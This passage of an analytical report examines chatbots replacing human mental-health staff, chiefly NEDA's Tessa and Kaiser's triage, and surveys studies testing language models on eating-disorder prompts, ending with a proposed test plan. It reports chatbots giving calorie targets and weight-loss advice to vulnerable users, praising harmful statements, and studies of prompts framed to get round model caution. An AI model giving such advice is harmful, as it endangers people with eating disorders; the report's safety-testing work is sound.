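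Another Kaiser spokesperson, Kathleen Chambers, made the broader claim to Romeo that licensed clinicians make all clinical assessments, triage and treatment decisions. Her claim is hard to reconcile with the scripts in the union's complaint, and could be true only if Kaiser doesn't count a clerk's choice between an urgent and an ordinary appointment as triage.

Kaiser's strongest reply is that patients can still reach a person. In KQED's *‘Unacceptable’: San Francisco Officials Question Kaiser’s Approach to AI in Mental Health*, the company called the e-visit "an additional path to getting care — not the only path", and said that every screen shows a number for reaching a live person. If clinicians answered that number, the e-visit would supplement staff rather than replace them. But new patients who phone for mental health care normally reach a clerk, and they get to a clinician straight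 away only if their answers to scripted questions call for it.

The remaining clinicians handle what the clerks and the questionnaire cannot. Khalsa said that on a typical day, up to a third of her calls are with patients who have struggled to get appropriate care. Some tell her they have been "sent all over the place". She and Marcucci-Morris now spend more of their time calming patients down and regaining their trust, which staff call service recovery. Marcucci-Morris typically meets patients about two weeks after their triage, and told CalMatters that by then their symptoms had become much more severe.

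These impressions come from staff in the middle of a contract dispute. It would be fairer to compare the share of patients whom the first therapist had to move to more urgent care before and after January 2024. Kaiser's records should contain those figures, but neither the union's complaints nor Kaiser's public statements include them.

On the evidence so far, Kaiser has replaced clinicians with software for one task, the first assessment of people who use the e-visit. It has replaced clinicians on the phone with cheaper staff who follow a script. It has not replaced its therapists, though the union warns that it will.

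### The strike and the regulator

That prediction was a major reason for the strike of 18 March 2026, when about 2,400 Kaiser therapists, psychologists and social workers stopped work for 24 hours. More than 23,000 Kaiser nurses joined them. AP reported that Kaiser was not using AI for therapy but that the union feared it would once the technology was good enough. The formal ground for the strike was narrower, an unfair labour practice charge in which NUHW accused Kaiser of overhauling triage without negotiating.

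Kaiser's 2025 agreement with its Southern California therapists says that the intention of new technologies, including AI, "is not to replace but to assist" them. Kaiser has refused to include the same statement in its Northern California contract. When the union's negotiators asked whether that meant layoffs, managers said they wanted "flexibility", according to the union.

Kaiser instead proposed a joint committee of managers, clinicians and union representatives to advise on AI. It had already reached an agreement on AI with another group of its unions, and MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal* calls that agreement a landmark. In June, Kaiser Permanente (2026) told staff that NUHW had rejected the committee outright. Kaiser Permanente's *NUHW bargaining next steps* (2026) shows that it was still offering the committee in August, along with a pay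 rise of 17.5% over four years.

Neither proposal would clearly have prevented the change to triage. The union's sentence was a statement of intent about technology, but Kaiser gave most of the phone work to clerks. The committee could only make recommendations. A clause protecting triage would have to specify who may decide how urgent a patient's case is.

The union makes that argument in its complaints to the regulator, saying that existing law reserves triage for licensed professionals. In July 2026 the Department of Managed Health Care confirmed that it was investigating the e-visit complaint but said the details were confidential. It told CalMatters that no union had previously complained to it about a health plan's use of algorithms or AI in mental health care. Kaiser's use of questionnaires had already drawn federal criticism. In February 2026, in a settlement with the US Department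 of Labor, it agreed to pay more than $28 million to patients who had gone outside its network for treatment. The Labor Department said Kaiser had "used patient responses to questionnaires to improperly prevent patients from receiving care". Kaiser says AI had nothing to do with that case.

San Francisco's Board of Supervisors took the therapists' side. It held a hearing on 21 July, which Kaiser declined to attend. The city and other local public employers had paid Kaiser $508 million in health premiums the year before, so the supervisors were speaking partly as a customer. On 1 September they adopted a resolution urging Kaiser to limit the use of AI in mental health care (Gokhale, 2026, *San Francisco supervisors call on Kaiser to limit use of AI*). It does not bind the company. When the resolution passed, four days of mediation in August had brought no progress, and the therapists had authorised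 a three-day strike without setting a date, according to NUHW's *Following Special Hearing, San Francisco Becomes First City to Pass Resolution* (2026).

### Contacts handled and problems solved

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after putting a voice bot on its phone line. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were increasing, and that managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank dropped the cuts and apologised to the staff. It admitted that it had not properly considered everything relevant and that the jobs were not redundant.

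The bank's and the union's figures may both have been right. A bot can handle 2,000 calls a week that staff would otherwise have taken, while total demand grows by 3,000. Some of that growth may even come from the bot, if callers whose problems it didn't solve call again.

A chatbot handles a contact when the conversation ends without a human responder, but it solves the problem only if the person got what they came for. Suppose a support desk gets 1,000 calls a week and its bot ends 700 of them. If 200 of those callers ring back and insist on a person, and another 100 give up, the bot has solved 400 problems and the staff have 500 calls to answer, not 300. A manager who cuts the staff by 70% because the bot ended 700 calls will have far too few people, and the calls that remain will probably be the longer and angrier ones.

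Klarna, a Swedish payments company, tried to measure more than how many conversations its chatbot handled. In February 2024 it announced that the chatbot, built with OpenAI, had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month. That was two thirds of its customer service chats and, by its estimate, the work of 700 full-time agents. Customers finished in under two minutes, down from eleven, and repeat enquiries fell by 25%. A fall in repeat enquiries is much better evidence of solved problems than a count of conversations.

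In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always speak to a person, but it did not bring back most of the old posts. It also kept the chatbot and used it more, although commentators often describe the episode as the chatbot's failure. In November 2025 Klarna said the chatbot was doing work equivalent to that of 853 agents.

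### What carries over to crisis work

The bank could reverse its decision within weeks because the 45 people had not yet left. That is a good reason for any service to keep its staff until it has seen several months of real demand, and a stronger one for a helpline than for a bank. NEDA did not keep its staff for such a period, and after 1 June 2023 it could not easily have reassembled its volunteers and the associates who trained them. Kaiser is better placed because it still employs clinicians who know how to do triage, and it could put them back on the phones if the regulator or its own figures gave it reason to.

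Klarna's measure of success, fewer repeat contacts, works badly for a crisis service. A shopper who doesn't ask about a refund again has probably received it, but someone who doesn't contact a crisis line again may be better, may have decided that nobody can help, or may be dead. A second contact isn't necessarily a sign of failure either. Young people kept returning to NEDA's chat because it was their only outlet, so trying to reduce repeat contacts would have meant trying to drive them away. A crisis service has to follow up to find out what happened, as the 988 centres do with people who reported suicidal thoughts.

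Companies also learn from complaints. A bank customer whose money goes to the wrong account notices and complains, but a depressed patient who gets a list of apps may assume that no other help is available and say nothing.

The largest difference between customer support and crisis support is the cost of an error. If automating a contact saves $5 and an average mistake costs $50 to fix, a company breaks even at one additional mistake in ten contacts. US government agencies value a life at more than $10 million when assessing safety rules. By that standard, a crisis service that saves $5 per contact breaks even at about one additional death in two million contacts. A trial of a few thousand users could not detect a rate that low. Only deaths beyond those caused by human staff's mistakes count here, and a chatbot that made fewer fatal mistakes than staff would be worth having even if it saved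 no money.

Many contacts with a helpline carry no such risk. Someone who wants opening hours or a list of local clinics is much like a bank customer, and a chatbot that answers these questions correctly leaves volunteers more time for everyone else. But it is hard to tell in advance which contacts are safe. For example, the Kaiser patient who had taken an overdose had phoned to book an appointment.

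## Scope: who the chatbot was built for and who came to it

Kaiser's booking script probably worked well enough for most callers, but not for one who had recently taken an overdose. A tool's scope, or intended use, is a task plus a population, and test results apply to the combination that the researchers tested. NEDA changed both the task and the population. An organisation that changes either one needs new evidence, or at least a good reason to think the old evidence still applies.

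### The Body Positive course

Tessa's course, Body Positive, grew out of Student Bodies, an online programme that uses cognitive behavioural therapy to teach people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Human moderators encouraged participants and commented on their progress. They spent more than 45 minutes with participants, according to MDedge, a medical news site. The developers knew the programme worked better with a moderator but thought this too expensive for the large number of people at risk, so they gave part of the moderator's job to a chatbot. Tessa was therefore designed to substitute for a course moderator, not a helpline volunteer.

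Chan and colleagues describe a course with an introduction and eight conversations, which covered the thin ideal, media images, everyday triggers such as clothing and advertisements, healthy eating, critical comments, exercise, bingeing, and how to keep up any progress. *Using Chatbot Technology to Improve Brazilian Adolescents’ Body Image and Mental Health* (Matheson, Smith and colleagues, 2023) reports that each conversation lasted ten minutes. Tessa went through them in a fixed order and encouraged users to do two a week, so a user could finish in about a month. The introduction warned that nobody was following the chat in real time and that some replies might seem off.

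The developers counted a woman aged 18 to 30 as at risk if she scored at least 47 out of 100 on a five-question scale of concern about weight and shape. The separate screen for existing eating disorders also ruled out cases below the threshold for a diagnosis. It detects about 90% of people with anorexia but only 55% of those with purging disorder, who vomit or take laxatives without bingeing, so a few participants probably had a disorder that it missed. The researchers recommended other sources of help, including NEDA's own helpline, to the people they excluded.

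### What the trial found

*Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (Fitzsimmons-Craft, Chan and colleagues, 2022) reported a randomised trial with 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder. Their average age was 21, and about 85% were White. The researchers offered the chatbot course to 352 of them, put the other 348 on a waiting list, and followed both groups for six months.

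| Outcome, compared with the waiting list | At 3 months | At 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Weight and shape concerns | Lower (d = −0.20) | Lower (d = −0.19) |
| Acceptance of the thin ideal | No difference | No difference |
| Overall eating disorder symptoms | Lower (d = −0.29) | No significant difference |
| Depression and anxiety | No difference | No difference |
| Odds of remaining free of an eating disorder | 2.37 times as high | 2.13 times as high |

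The statistic d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. A d of 0.2, which researchers conventionally call small, means that the typical woman in the chatbot group improved more than about 58% of the women on the waiting list did.

The result on new eating disorders is more impressive. If 80 of every 100 women on the waiting list were still free of a disorder after six months, odds 2.13 times as high would mean about 90 of every 100 in the chatbot group. The confidence interval for that ratio, 1.26 to 3.59, would put the number between 83 and 93. Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues wrote only that the course "may" reduce the onset of eating disorders, but a course this cheap would be well worth having even if the lower figure were the true one.

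Evelyn Attia, a psychiatrist who sat on NEDA's research advisory council, praised the study to MDedge but called its structure "very preliminary". She said it was hard to know how Tessa compared with other kinds of help because the comparison group got nothing during the trial.

### How the population grew

NEDA widened the group of people Tessa would serve before the chatbot opened to the public and a year before deciding to close the helpline. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, the psychologist who led Tessa's development, supported the change. She told MDedge that NEDA would offer the chatbot to people who screened positive for an eating disorder, whom the trial had excluded, as well as to those at high risk. She was delighted with the speed of the launch, calling it "the fastest research-to-practice translation I've ever seen".

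NEDA's later publicity described the chatbot even more broadly. In a 2022 Instagram post, NEDA invited people to try "a wellness chatbot" that taught coping skills, according to Jordan News' *A wellness chatbot is offline after its ‘harmful’ on weight loss*. By March 2023 NEDA was telling its volunteers that Tessa would serve "individuals and families", although nobody had designed the course for worried parents.

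Answers to NEDA's online screening questionnaire suggest that few visitors matched the women in the trial. D'Adamo, Smolar and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence, characteristics, and correlates of probable avoidant/restrictive food intake disorder*, analysed the answers of 50,082 US adults who completed it in 2022. About 86% had a probable eating disorder and 9.6% were at risk of one. Only 3,073 people (6%) were both at risk and aged 18 to 34, and that number includes men and people over 30, who could not have joined the trial.

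These were people who took a questionnaire, not helpline users, and a positive screen is not a diagnosis. But if Tessa's visitors were at all similar, the trial offered direct evidence about fewer than one in ten of them. NEDA ran the questionnaire, so it could have looked up these proportions before deciding what to do with the helpline.

Some people who used Tessa were in distress. Joanna Kandel, who runs the National Alliance for Eating Disorders, told Jordan News that the group's helpline had received calls from people who were very upset by their conversations with the chatbot, though she didn't say how many.

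### From the trial to the helpline's users

To justify sending the helpline's users to Tessa on the strength of the trial, one would have to accept all of the following:

1. The course helps young women who are at risk of an eating disorder.
2. It also helps people who already have an eating disorder, or at least does them no harm.
3. It works for children, men, older people and relatives.
4. It gives people what they contacted the helpline for.
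5. It helps them about as much as a volunteer would.

The trial supports only the claim about young women at risk. The other four claims could still be true, but if each had a 70% chance of being true, independent of the rest, the chance that all four are true would be about 24%.

Cognitive behavioural therapy is the recommended first treatment for eating disorders, so a course that draws on it might well help people who are already ill. But a lesson that asks for a healthy eating goal is riskier for someone who is starving herself than for someone who only dislikes her body. According to WHYY, in May 2023 the developers were still working on further lessons about bingeing, weight concerns and regular eating, and users could not yet get them.

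Fitzsimmons-Craft's team has since developed a separate chatbot, with its own trial, for people who have an eating disorder. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Optimization* describes a plan to recruit 800 adults who binge or purge and are not in treatment. The trial excludes people with anorexia, people at high risk of suicide, and people who are only at risk of an eating disorder, so a woman who qualified for Tessa's trial could not join this one. The new chatbot, like Tessa, is rule-based. Fitzsimmons-Craft said in WashU's *Eating disorder chat tool could improve access to care* (2025) that her goal "has never been to replace people."

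The team has been just as careful about age. It is adapting its prevention course for 13- to 17-year-olds and testing it on 400 of them, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Adolescent Chatbot (EMBody)*. Other developers have also set age limits. Matheson and colleagues tested a chatbot called Topity on Brazilians aged 13 to 18. In *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists*, Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues (2025) tested one on people aged 16 and over who were waiting for treatment. The 11-year-olds who wrote to NEDA's helpline would have been too young for any of these trials.

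Even a user of the right age who did not have an eating disorder might have wanted something other than a course. People contacted the helpline to find a clinic, to understand an illness, or to talk to someone who had been through it. "I don't think it's an open-ended tool for you to talk to," Fitzsimmons-Craft told WHYY about Tessa, adding that users should not expect the "listening ear" that the helpline may have offered. NEDA also wanted Tessa to guide people to educational material on its website, according to Gizmodo. This is closer to what the volunteers did, but the trial did not test it.

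Nobody compared Tessa with the volunteers, and a small improvement over a waiting list doesn't show whether it would have helped people as much as they did. No published trial of the helpline appears in the news coverage either, so the volunteers may have helped less than they and their users believed. But an organisation that replaces a service should have some evidence that the new one is at least as good for the same people.

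### Had the helpline outgrown its own scope?

NEDA's managers also argued that the helpline was meant for information and referrals but was serving people in crisis whom it was not equipped to help. Tessa would later do the same. This mismatch was a serious problem, and NEDA was right to act on it.

The argument is even stronger against Tessa than against the volunteers, because a volunteer chatting with a suicidal child could at least get a paid associate to take over.

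It partly supports closing the helpline without a substitute, because NEDA would no longer have been responsible for emergencies it could not handle. But closure also ended the work within the helpline's scope. The 11-year-old in Greece, for example, was not asking for emergency help, and the 988 crisis line that NEDA recommended serves the United States.

NEDA could instead have narrowed the helpline. Volunteers would have explained at the start that they offered information and referrals. They would have asked every user about immediate danger and passed anyone who reported it to a crisis line. Most of their useful work could have continued. However, people in emergencies would still have contacted the helpline, and narrowing it might not have removed the legal duty NEDA had cited to report those emergencies.

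So the volunteers would have needed some training in any case. Training 165 volunteers for 15 hours each, as Crisis Text Line does, would have taken about 2,500 hours, plus 15 more for each replacement. Hiring enough qualified supervisors to cover every shift would probably have cost more. Liz Thompson, NEDA's chief executive, told Michigan Public that limited resources forced "difficult choices", but she didn't estimate what a safer helpline would have cost.

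On the scope argument alone, NEDA should have narrowed the helpline and trained its volunteers to recognise an emergency. Closing it would have been reasonable only if NEDA could not afford these changes and had first found another organisation to take over the information and referrals. It might have found one, since the National Alliance for Eating Disorders later took over NEDA's telephone number.

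### JEM, a chatbot for people who may already be ill

JEM is a rule-based chatbot about body image and eating disorders that launched in Australia in January 2023 and in Canada in September 2024. Unlike Tessa's developers, its makers planned for users who might already have an eating disorder. They designed it with parents, health professionals, and people aged 13 and over who had experience of eating disorders or body image concerns. It gives information about eating disorders and where to find help, and offers ten scripted exercises, such as mindful breathing, that each take less than five minutes.

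*Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* (Sharp, Marini and colleagues, 2026) evaluated JEM's first six months in each country. An optional survey about the chatbot as a whole drew 230 responses. In 57% of them, the user gave a possible eating disorder as a reason for coming. These users were within JEM's scope, but Tessa's trial would have excluded many of them.

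About 92% of respondents found the information they were looking for, and average satisfaction was 76 out of 100 in Australia and 79 in Canada. About two thirds intended to seek further support. The largest change in mood followed an exercise on managing emotions. Average ratings of feeling depressed, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 49 to 34 across 34 Australian responses and from 48 to 32 across 44 Canadian ones. Happiness barely changed after any of the exercises.

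But the study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a short break or from users expecting to feel better. The ratings also don't show whether any improvement lasted until the next day. Sharp and colleagues did not measure eating disorder symptoms or behaviour, and only four of the ten exercises had enough responses to analyse. Demand during the pandemic led them to release JEM quickly, without first running a randomised trial.

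The respondents were probably unusual users as well. JEM recorded 8,194 sessions over the two periods, or about 36 for every completed overall survey. Sessions averaged fewer than six interactions in Australia and about four in Canada, so many people must have left quickly. Those who completed a questionnaire presumably liked JEM better than those who left.

JEM's makers did plan for messages outside its scope. If JEM cannot match a message to a prepared answer, it replies that it is "just a simple bot", directs the user to its buttons and lists crisis services. If it detects a phrase about suicide or self-harm, it stops the normal conversation and gives contact details for 24-hour services. JEM does not transfer the user to these services, so the user still has to make the call.

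Users reported no harm during the study, which is mildly reassuring. But JEM is anonymous, so the researchers could not follow up with anyone who left, and they did not assess every safety outcome. Tessa had been open to the public for about eight months before NEDA passed on the complaint about its snack advice.

JEM's scope therefore fits its users much better than Tessa's did, though the evidence that it helps them is weaker. Tessa had a proper trial, but the participants were not the people NEDA needed it to serve. An organisation choosing a chatbot needs one that both fits its users and has been properly tested.

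### A scope statement for Tessa

An organisation can avoid much of this confusion by writing down a chatbot's scope before launch, in words that users can understand. The statement should cover what the chatbot does and does not do, whom it is for, what the evidence is, and where everyone else should go. For Tessa in 2022, it could have read:

> Tessa teaches Body Positive, a course of eight ten-minute conversations about body image and eating habits. It does not answer general questions, recommend treatment or give advice on losing weight. Nobody reads the conversations as they happen. The course is for women aged 18 to 30 who worry a great deal about their weight or shape but do not have an eating disorder. In a trial with 700 such women, those offered the course worried slightly less afterwards than those on a waiting list. We do not know whether it is safe or useful for people who have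 an eating disorder, people under 18, men, or relatives looking for advice. Before you start, we will ask some screening questions. If your answers suggest an eating disorder, we will put you in touch with our helpline instead. If you are thinking of harming yourself, call or text 988 now.

Few people read such a notice closely, so the service has to rely mainly on the screening questions. NEDA already had suitable questions on its website and could have used the results to send people at risk to Tessa and people with a probable disorder to a volunteer. Because the screen misses some disorders, the rule against weight-loss advice would have to apply to everyone sent to Tessa. A drawback of strict screening is that some of the people it turns away will find no other help.

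A written scope also lets staff check whether visitors are the people the chatbot was built for. If the screening answers of the first few hundred visitors had shown that only one in 16 belonged to the intended group, NEDA would have known within weeks that most of them needed a different tool.

NEDA would have had to revise the statement whenever it changed its plans. To offer Tessa to people with an eating disorder, it would have had to delete the exclusion and cite a supporting trial, but none existed. From 1 June 2023, the promise to put people in touch with "our helpline" would have been false. NEDA could have substituted another charity's number, but it would first have had to ask whether that charity had enough staff to take the calls.

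## Testing: what was tested and what went live

A chatbot can help its users on average and still give a few of them dangerous advice, and it can change after it passes its tests. Testers therefore have to find out whether it helps, how bad its worst replies are, and whether the public is using the version they tested. For Tessa, the randomised trial measured the average benefit for young women at risk, and researchers in another study checked the chatbot's transcripts for bad replies. But NEDA has said that in 2023 it did not know the chatbot on its website had gained a generative feature, which neither study had covered.

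### What the transcript reviewers found

Between September 2019 and May 2020, 2,409 people sent Tessa 52,129 messages and received about 105,000 in return. Chan and colleagues divided the transcripts among seven team members and reviewed them every month from December. They looked for technical faults, unsuitable replies and exchanges that didn't flow. They had no written criteria, so each reviewer brought whatever seemed worth discussing to a weekly meeting.

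Tessa gave misplaced praise to other messages besides "Don't eat." One lesson asked users when they had felt best about their bodies. A user answered, "When I was underweight and could see my bones." Tessa replied that it was awesome to recognise such a moment and that they should keep working on making the user feel this good more often. Another user, asked to name some good qualities, wrote that they had none and that their family didn't like them. Tessa replied, "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!"

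The team replaced most of the praise with neutral lines. They also used the vendor's tone-detection algorithm, so that a user who wrote "I hate myself" would get a sympathetic line about how hard it can be to remember one's good qualities. This clearly improved the replies to self-critical users, but it probably did less for the user who missed being underweight, because that user's message was positive in tone and dangerous in content. The chatbot also misread simpler answers, once taking "No, sorry" for a yes.

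The crisis module fired nine times, including the false alarm over "hurting myself" that trapped a user in a loop. The team switched off trigger words that had nothing to do with the course, such as "change the subject", which had pulled another user out of a lesson. They rightly left the crisis module running in case of a real emergency, although the same false alarm could happen again. The study doesn't report how many of the nine alarms were genuine or how many people in danger set off no alarm, so we can't tell much from the figure about how well the module worked.

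Tessa could not answer most questions, and the team could only write replies that acknowledged this and sent the user back to the lesson. One user asked whether to eat when hungry or to have three meals and two snacks a day, "Because those aren't the same". Tessa replied with a picture of a hunger scale, which did not answer a question that is important for someone with disordered eating. But a program limited to such replies also cannot recommend a calorie deficit. A generative feature removes the frustration of unanswered questions along with this protection against harmful advice.

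From 10 March 2020, after many repairs, the team reviewed another 26,305 lines of users' messages and found only a few minor errors. They acknowledged that they had not measured whether the reviewers agreed with one another or whether the repairs made the course more effective.

### Under a second and a half per line

The reviewers spent at most 60 hours on about 157,000 lines, or just under 1.4 seconds a line. Most people take about six seconds to read a full 160-character text message, so the reviewers must have skimmed.

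Skimming can work well for a scripted chatbot. Two thirds of the lines came from Tessa, which sent the same lines to everybody, and a reviewer who skipped those had about four seconds for each user's message. Faults in a script also repeat, so reviewers have many chances to notice them. Suppose a bad line goes to 500 users and a tired reviewer notices it only once in every 100 times. The chance that somebody catches it is still over 99%, compared with 1% for a dangerous reply that a generative chatbot writes only once.

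Dangerous advice is also harder to spot than a broken conversation. If a user asks about calories and the chatbot politely replies with a calorie target, the conversation seems to be going well. The reviewers concentrated on faults that spoiled the experience for users, such as loops and messages that wouldn't stop.

Users may not notice the danger either. In *Private Yet Social* (2024), Choi, Kim and colleagues gave 26 people with eating disorders a generative chatbot called WellnessBot for ten days. They warned participants that it might behave unexpectedly and asked them to judge its replies critically. Some replies were unsuitable for people with eating disorders, including some to users who were pleased about losing weight. None of the participants questioned these replies, and many felt the chatbot had helped their recovery. A charity therefore cannot take high satisfaction and a lack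 of complaints as evidence that its chatbot is safe.

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find the few chatbot conversations that need careful reading. A language model searched 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a generative chatbot for mental health, and flagged 800 that might mention suicide or self-harm. Clinicians then read the 344 of these that Ash's own warning system had not picked up. Nobody read the conversations that the language model missed, so the audit gives only a minimum number of failures. It also didn't cover eating disorders, and most of the paper's authors work for Ash's maker. But a charity could use the same method to search for conversations that mention calories or weight.

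### The dispute over "rule-based"

Chan and colleagues called Tessa rule-based for most of their paper. Near the end, they called it a hybrid because of the vendor's tone algorithm and crisis monitoring.

After NEDA withdrew the chatbot, Sharp, Torous and West (2023), in *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders*, argued that Tessa was "not truly rule-based". Sharp helped develop the Australian chatbot JEM. The paper cited replies like the one about great qualities as evidence, but these don't support the claim. The program sent that prewritten line regardless of what the user had typed, which is a typical failure of a rule-based chatbot.

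They had a better point about the tone algorithm. The vendor owned it, which made it harder to predict which prewritten line a particular user would get. Choi and colleagues go further and describe Tessa as based on a large language model. That description is wrong for the version in the trial but may be right for the one that gave Sharon Maxwell a calorie target.

Much of the disagreement arises because people used the name "Tessa" for at least two systems. NEDA's spokeswoman accurately described the chatbot from the trial when she said in May 2023 that Tessa "can't go off script". A charity choosing a chatbot would learn more by asking the vendor whether any part of the product can send a sentence nobody has approved, and by asking again after every update.

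### Why the trial result did not carry over

*All in the Name of Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary on AI in eating disorder care, mentions Tessa's 2023 suspension as a case in which flaws appeared despite validation in a randomised trial. Tessa is a poor example of this because the trial tested prewritten replies. None of the 352 women offered the course could have received generated dieting advice, so the trial did not measure the effects of such advice.

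The course was still there, and users who kept to it may have benefited as before, but an average can hide serious harm to a few users. Suppose the new feature made one user in 100 worse by one standard deviation. The average benefit would fall by only 0.01 standard deviations, from about 0.20 to 0.19, which is too small a difference for a trial with 700 participants to detect.

Sharp and colleagues warned in the same commentary that nobody can assume an AI chatbot will give the same results after an upgrade. Later tests by Stamatis and colleagues support this warning. They gave the same eating disorder prompts to three successive versions of OpenAI's GPT-5, and the share of harmful replies was 18% for GPT-5, 58% for GPT-5.1 and 54% for GPT-5.2. If a charity had approved a chatbot running on GPT-5 and its vendor had then moved to GPT-5.1, the rate of harmful replies could have tripled without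 anyone changing the charity's instructions. Ash did better, at 8.4%. Stamatis and colleagues had a commercial reason to make Ash look good, but no obvious reason to favour one version of GPT-5 over another.

The settings around a model also matter. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested Claude Sonnet 5 on single messages about disordered eating that posed a potential risk. Without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation, 97.10% of the replies were harmless. With the system prompt on the company's own website, the figure was 99.55%, so the harmful share was more than six times as high without it. A vendor normally builds on the version without this prompt and has to write its own. Someone at a charity who tries the public website and likes the answers may therefore have tested a safer product than the one their users will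 get.

A newer model is not necessarily safer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the new model gave undesirable replies to harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, across all the topics tested.

### How newer models answer questions about food

Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Food Noise & False Safety*, tested three generative models for the hazard that led to Tessa's shutdown. They built 11,712 prompts by joining a statement about the user to a request. The statement might be harmless ("I want to eat well"), disclose an eating disorder, or try to get round the model's caution, for example by claiming that the user is a doctor. Requests ranged from a recommendation for the day's food to a meal plan of no more than 1,000 calories. A co-author who is a clinician specialising in eating disorders rated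 268 of the replies. The table gives the share of these replies that contained advice the clinician judged unsafe.

| What the user wrote | Llama 3.1 (8B) | Qwen 2.5 (7B) | Gemma 2 (9B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless statement, ordinary request | 30% | 4% | 32% |
| Harmless statement, risky request | 71% | 71% | 71% |
| Worrying statement, ordinary request | 67% | 91% | Refused every time |
| Worrying statement, risky request | 90% | 68% | 0% |

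Each percentage is based on at most 23 replies, so small differences between the models mean little. The paper also reports that only 44.7% of replies were safe overall, but that figure seems to apply only to the replies that gave advice. The clinician judged every full refusal safe, and with those included, the paper's breakdown implies that between 52% and 60% of the 268 replies were safe.

The clinician also set a strict standard. Telling a person with anorexia that they may eat butter could count as unsafe, because asking permission to eat can help keep the illness going. Many of the replies rated unsafe were therefore much milder than Tessa's calorie targets.

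Gemma's results show why a helpline should not rely on users to disclose their illness. Across the full set of prompts, it refused 94% of ordinary requests that followed a worrying statement, but complied with 95% of risky requests when the user gave no such sign. Many people with an eating disorder hide it or don't recognise it, so Gemma would have given them the meal plan.

Some replies first recommended seeing a specialist, then gave the diet advice anyway. Pucci and colleagues counted these as unsafe because the user could still follow the advice. Tessa had done much the same when it told Alexis Conason how many calories to cut and suggested that she consult a dietitian. Refusing every question about food would avoid this problem, but the clinicians who advised the study warned that merely redirecting people may not help those who are isolated. Refusing to answer a frightened person who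 asks about butter is also a failure, though a less dangerous one.

All three models are small and date from 2024, so the results don't describe the best systems of late 2026, but they are relevant to a charity that wants a cheap model on its own computers. Newer open models have similar weaknesses. *Safer for Whom?* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on 97 real questions from an online eating disorder forum. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who led Tessa's development, co-wrote the paper. The team sent each question alone and then with 16 short profiles of the person asking, varying gender, race and body mass index (BMI). Most profiles also hinted at an eating disorder.

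High-risk replies were about twice as common when the models saw only the question, even though many of the questions contained slang from eating disorder communities. Replies to people with a high BMI were also less safe, scoring about 15 points lower on a scale from 0 to 100 for two of the models and 25 points lower for the third. This matters for people like Conason, who had told Tessa that she had gained a lot of weight. People of any weight can have an eating disorder, and heavier people may be more likely both to ask for a diet and to be given one.

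The commercial models do better on some tests. Judging by Anthropic's figures, a recent Claude model seldom gives a harmful reply to a single risky message about eating. The review *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* cites evidence that language models can respond to eating disorder symptoms with empathy and clinically appropriate content. A fair comparison with Tessa should take these results into account.

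Chatbots have more trouble with longer conversations. The company mpathic had clinicians write conversations with both obvious and subtle signs of risk, and trained clinicians rated the replies of six leading models. *New AI Benchmarking Reveals Leading AI Chatbots* (2026), published by mpathic, reports that all six did worse on eating disorders than on suicide. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) quotes mpathic's co-founder, Danielle Schlosser, as saying that the quality of advice tends to fall as a conversation goes on. AI companies pay mpathic to help improve their models, so it benefits when tests find faults, but Anthropic noticed something similar in its own product. In longer conversations, Claude Sonnet 5 was slightly more likely than its predecessor to work out a user's BMI or calorie needs when there was no reason to.

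### A test plan for Tessa

NEDA could have found the dieting advice before Maxwell did, without spending much. The plan below assumes that the charity has little money and the vendor cooperates.

1. **Fix the version.** The vendor states in writing which model, instructions and optional features are switched on. Testers use the chatbot through the charity's public website, as a visitor would.
2. **Collect 40 opening questions.** People who have recovered from an eating disorder write half of them. Helpline volunteers and clinicians write the rest from what callers really ask. The vendor doesn't see the questions, so it cannot prepare answers to them.
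3. **Ask each question as five different people.** One doesn't mention any illness, one is in treatment for anorexia, one is heavy and binges, one is 13, and one is a parent.
4. **Keep going for ten messages.** The tester asks for details, changes the subject to weight, and tries again if the chatbot doesn't answer.
5. **Decide in advance what counts as a failure.** Any calorie target, any rate of weight loss, any instruction to weigh or measure oneself, and any praise for eating less is a failure. Advice to see a professional doesn't cancel it.
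6. **Have two clinicians read every conversation in full.** They work separately and then compare their ratings.
7. **Don't launch after a single failure.** The vendor repairs the fault, and the testers repeat the whole set.

This makes 200 conversations. If the chatbot gave forbidden advice in one of every 50 conversations, the testers would have about a 98% chance of catching it at least once. At 15 minutes for each conversation and five minutes for each clinician to read it, the work would take about 83 hours, somewhat more than the reading time for the original transcripts. Much rarer faults would be missed. To have a 95% chance of catching a fault that occurs once in 1,000 conversations, the testers would need about 3,000 conversations.

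The ten-message rule matters because Tessa's failure was easy to miss at first. Gizmodo's reporter got no answer to the first messages and could have concluded that the chatbot was useless but harmless. Maxwell got the calorie figures only because she kept asking for details.

Testers who have had an eating disorder know terms that other testers would probably not think to use. One of the forum questions, as Wang and colleagues paraphrase it, came from someone close to their "UGW" ("ultimate goal weight") who wanted to lose 20 pounds in a month. Sharp and colleagues also wanted people with this experience on any team that builds such a chatbot. But Choi and colleagues' participants, who had the same experience, questioned nothing, perhaps because they were still ill and were using the chatbot for support. The charity should therefore choose testers who are well, tell them to look for harm,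 and let them stop whenever they like. Clinicians should make the final judgement.

The list includes a 13-year-old because children contact these services. In *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas*, researchers posed as teenagers, and the chatbots' advice on eating ranged from supporting a balanced diet to encouraging food restriction.

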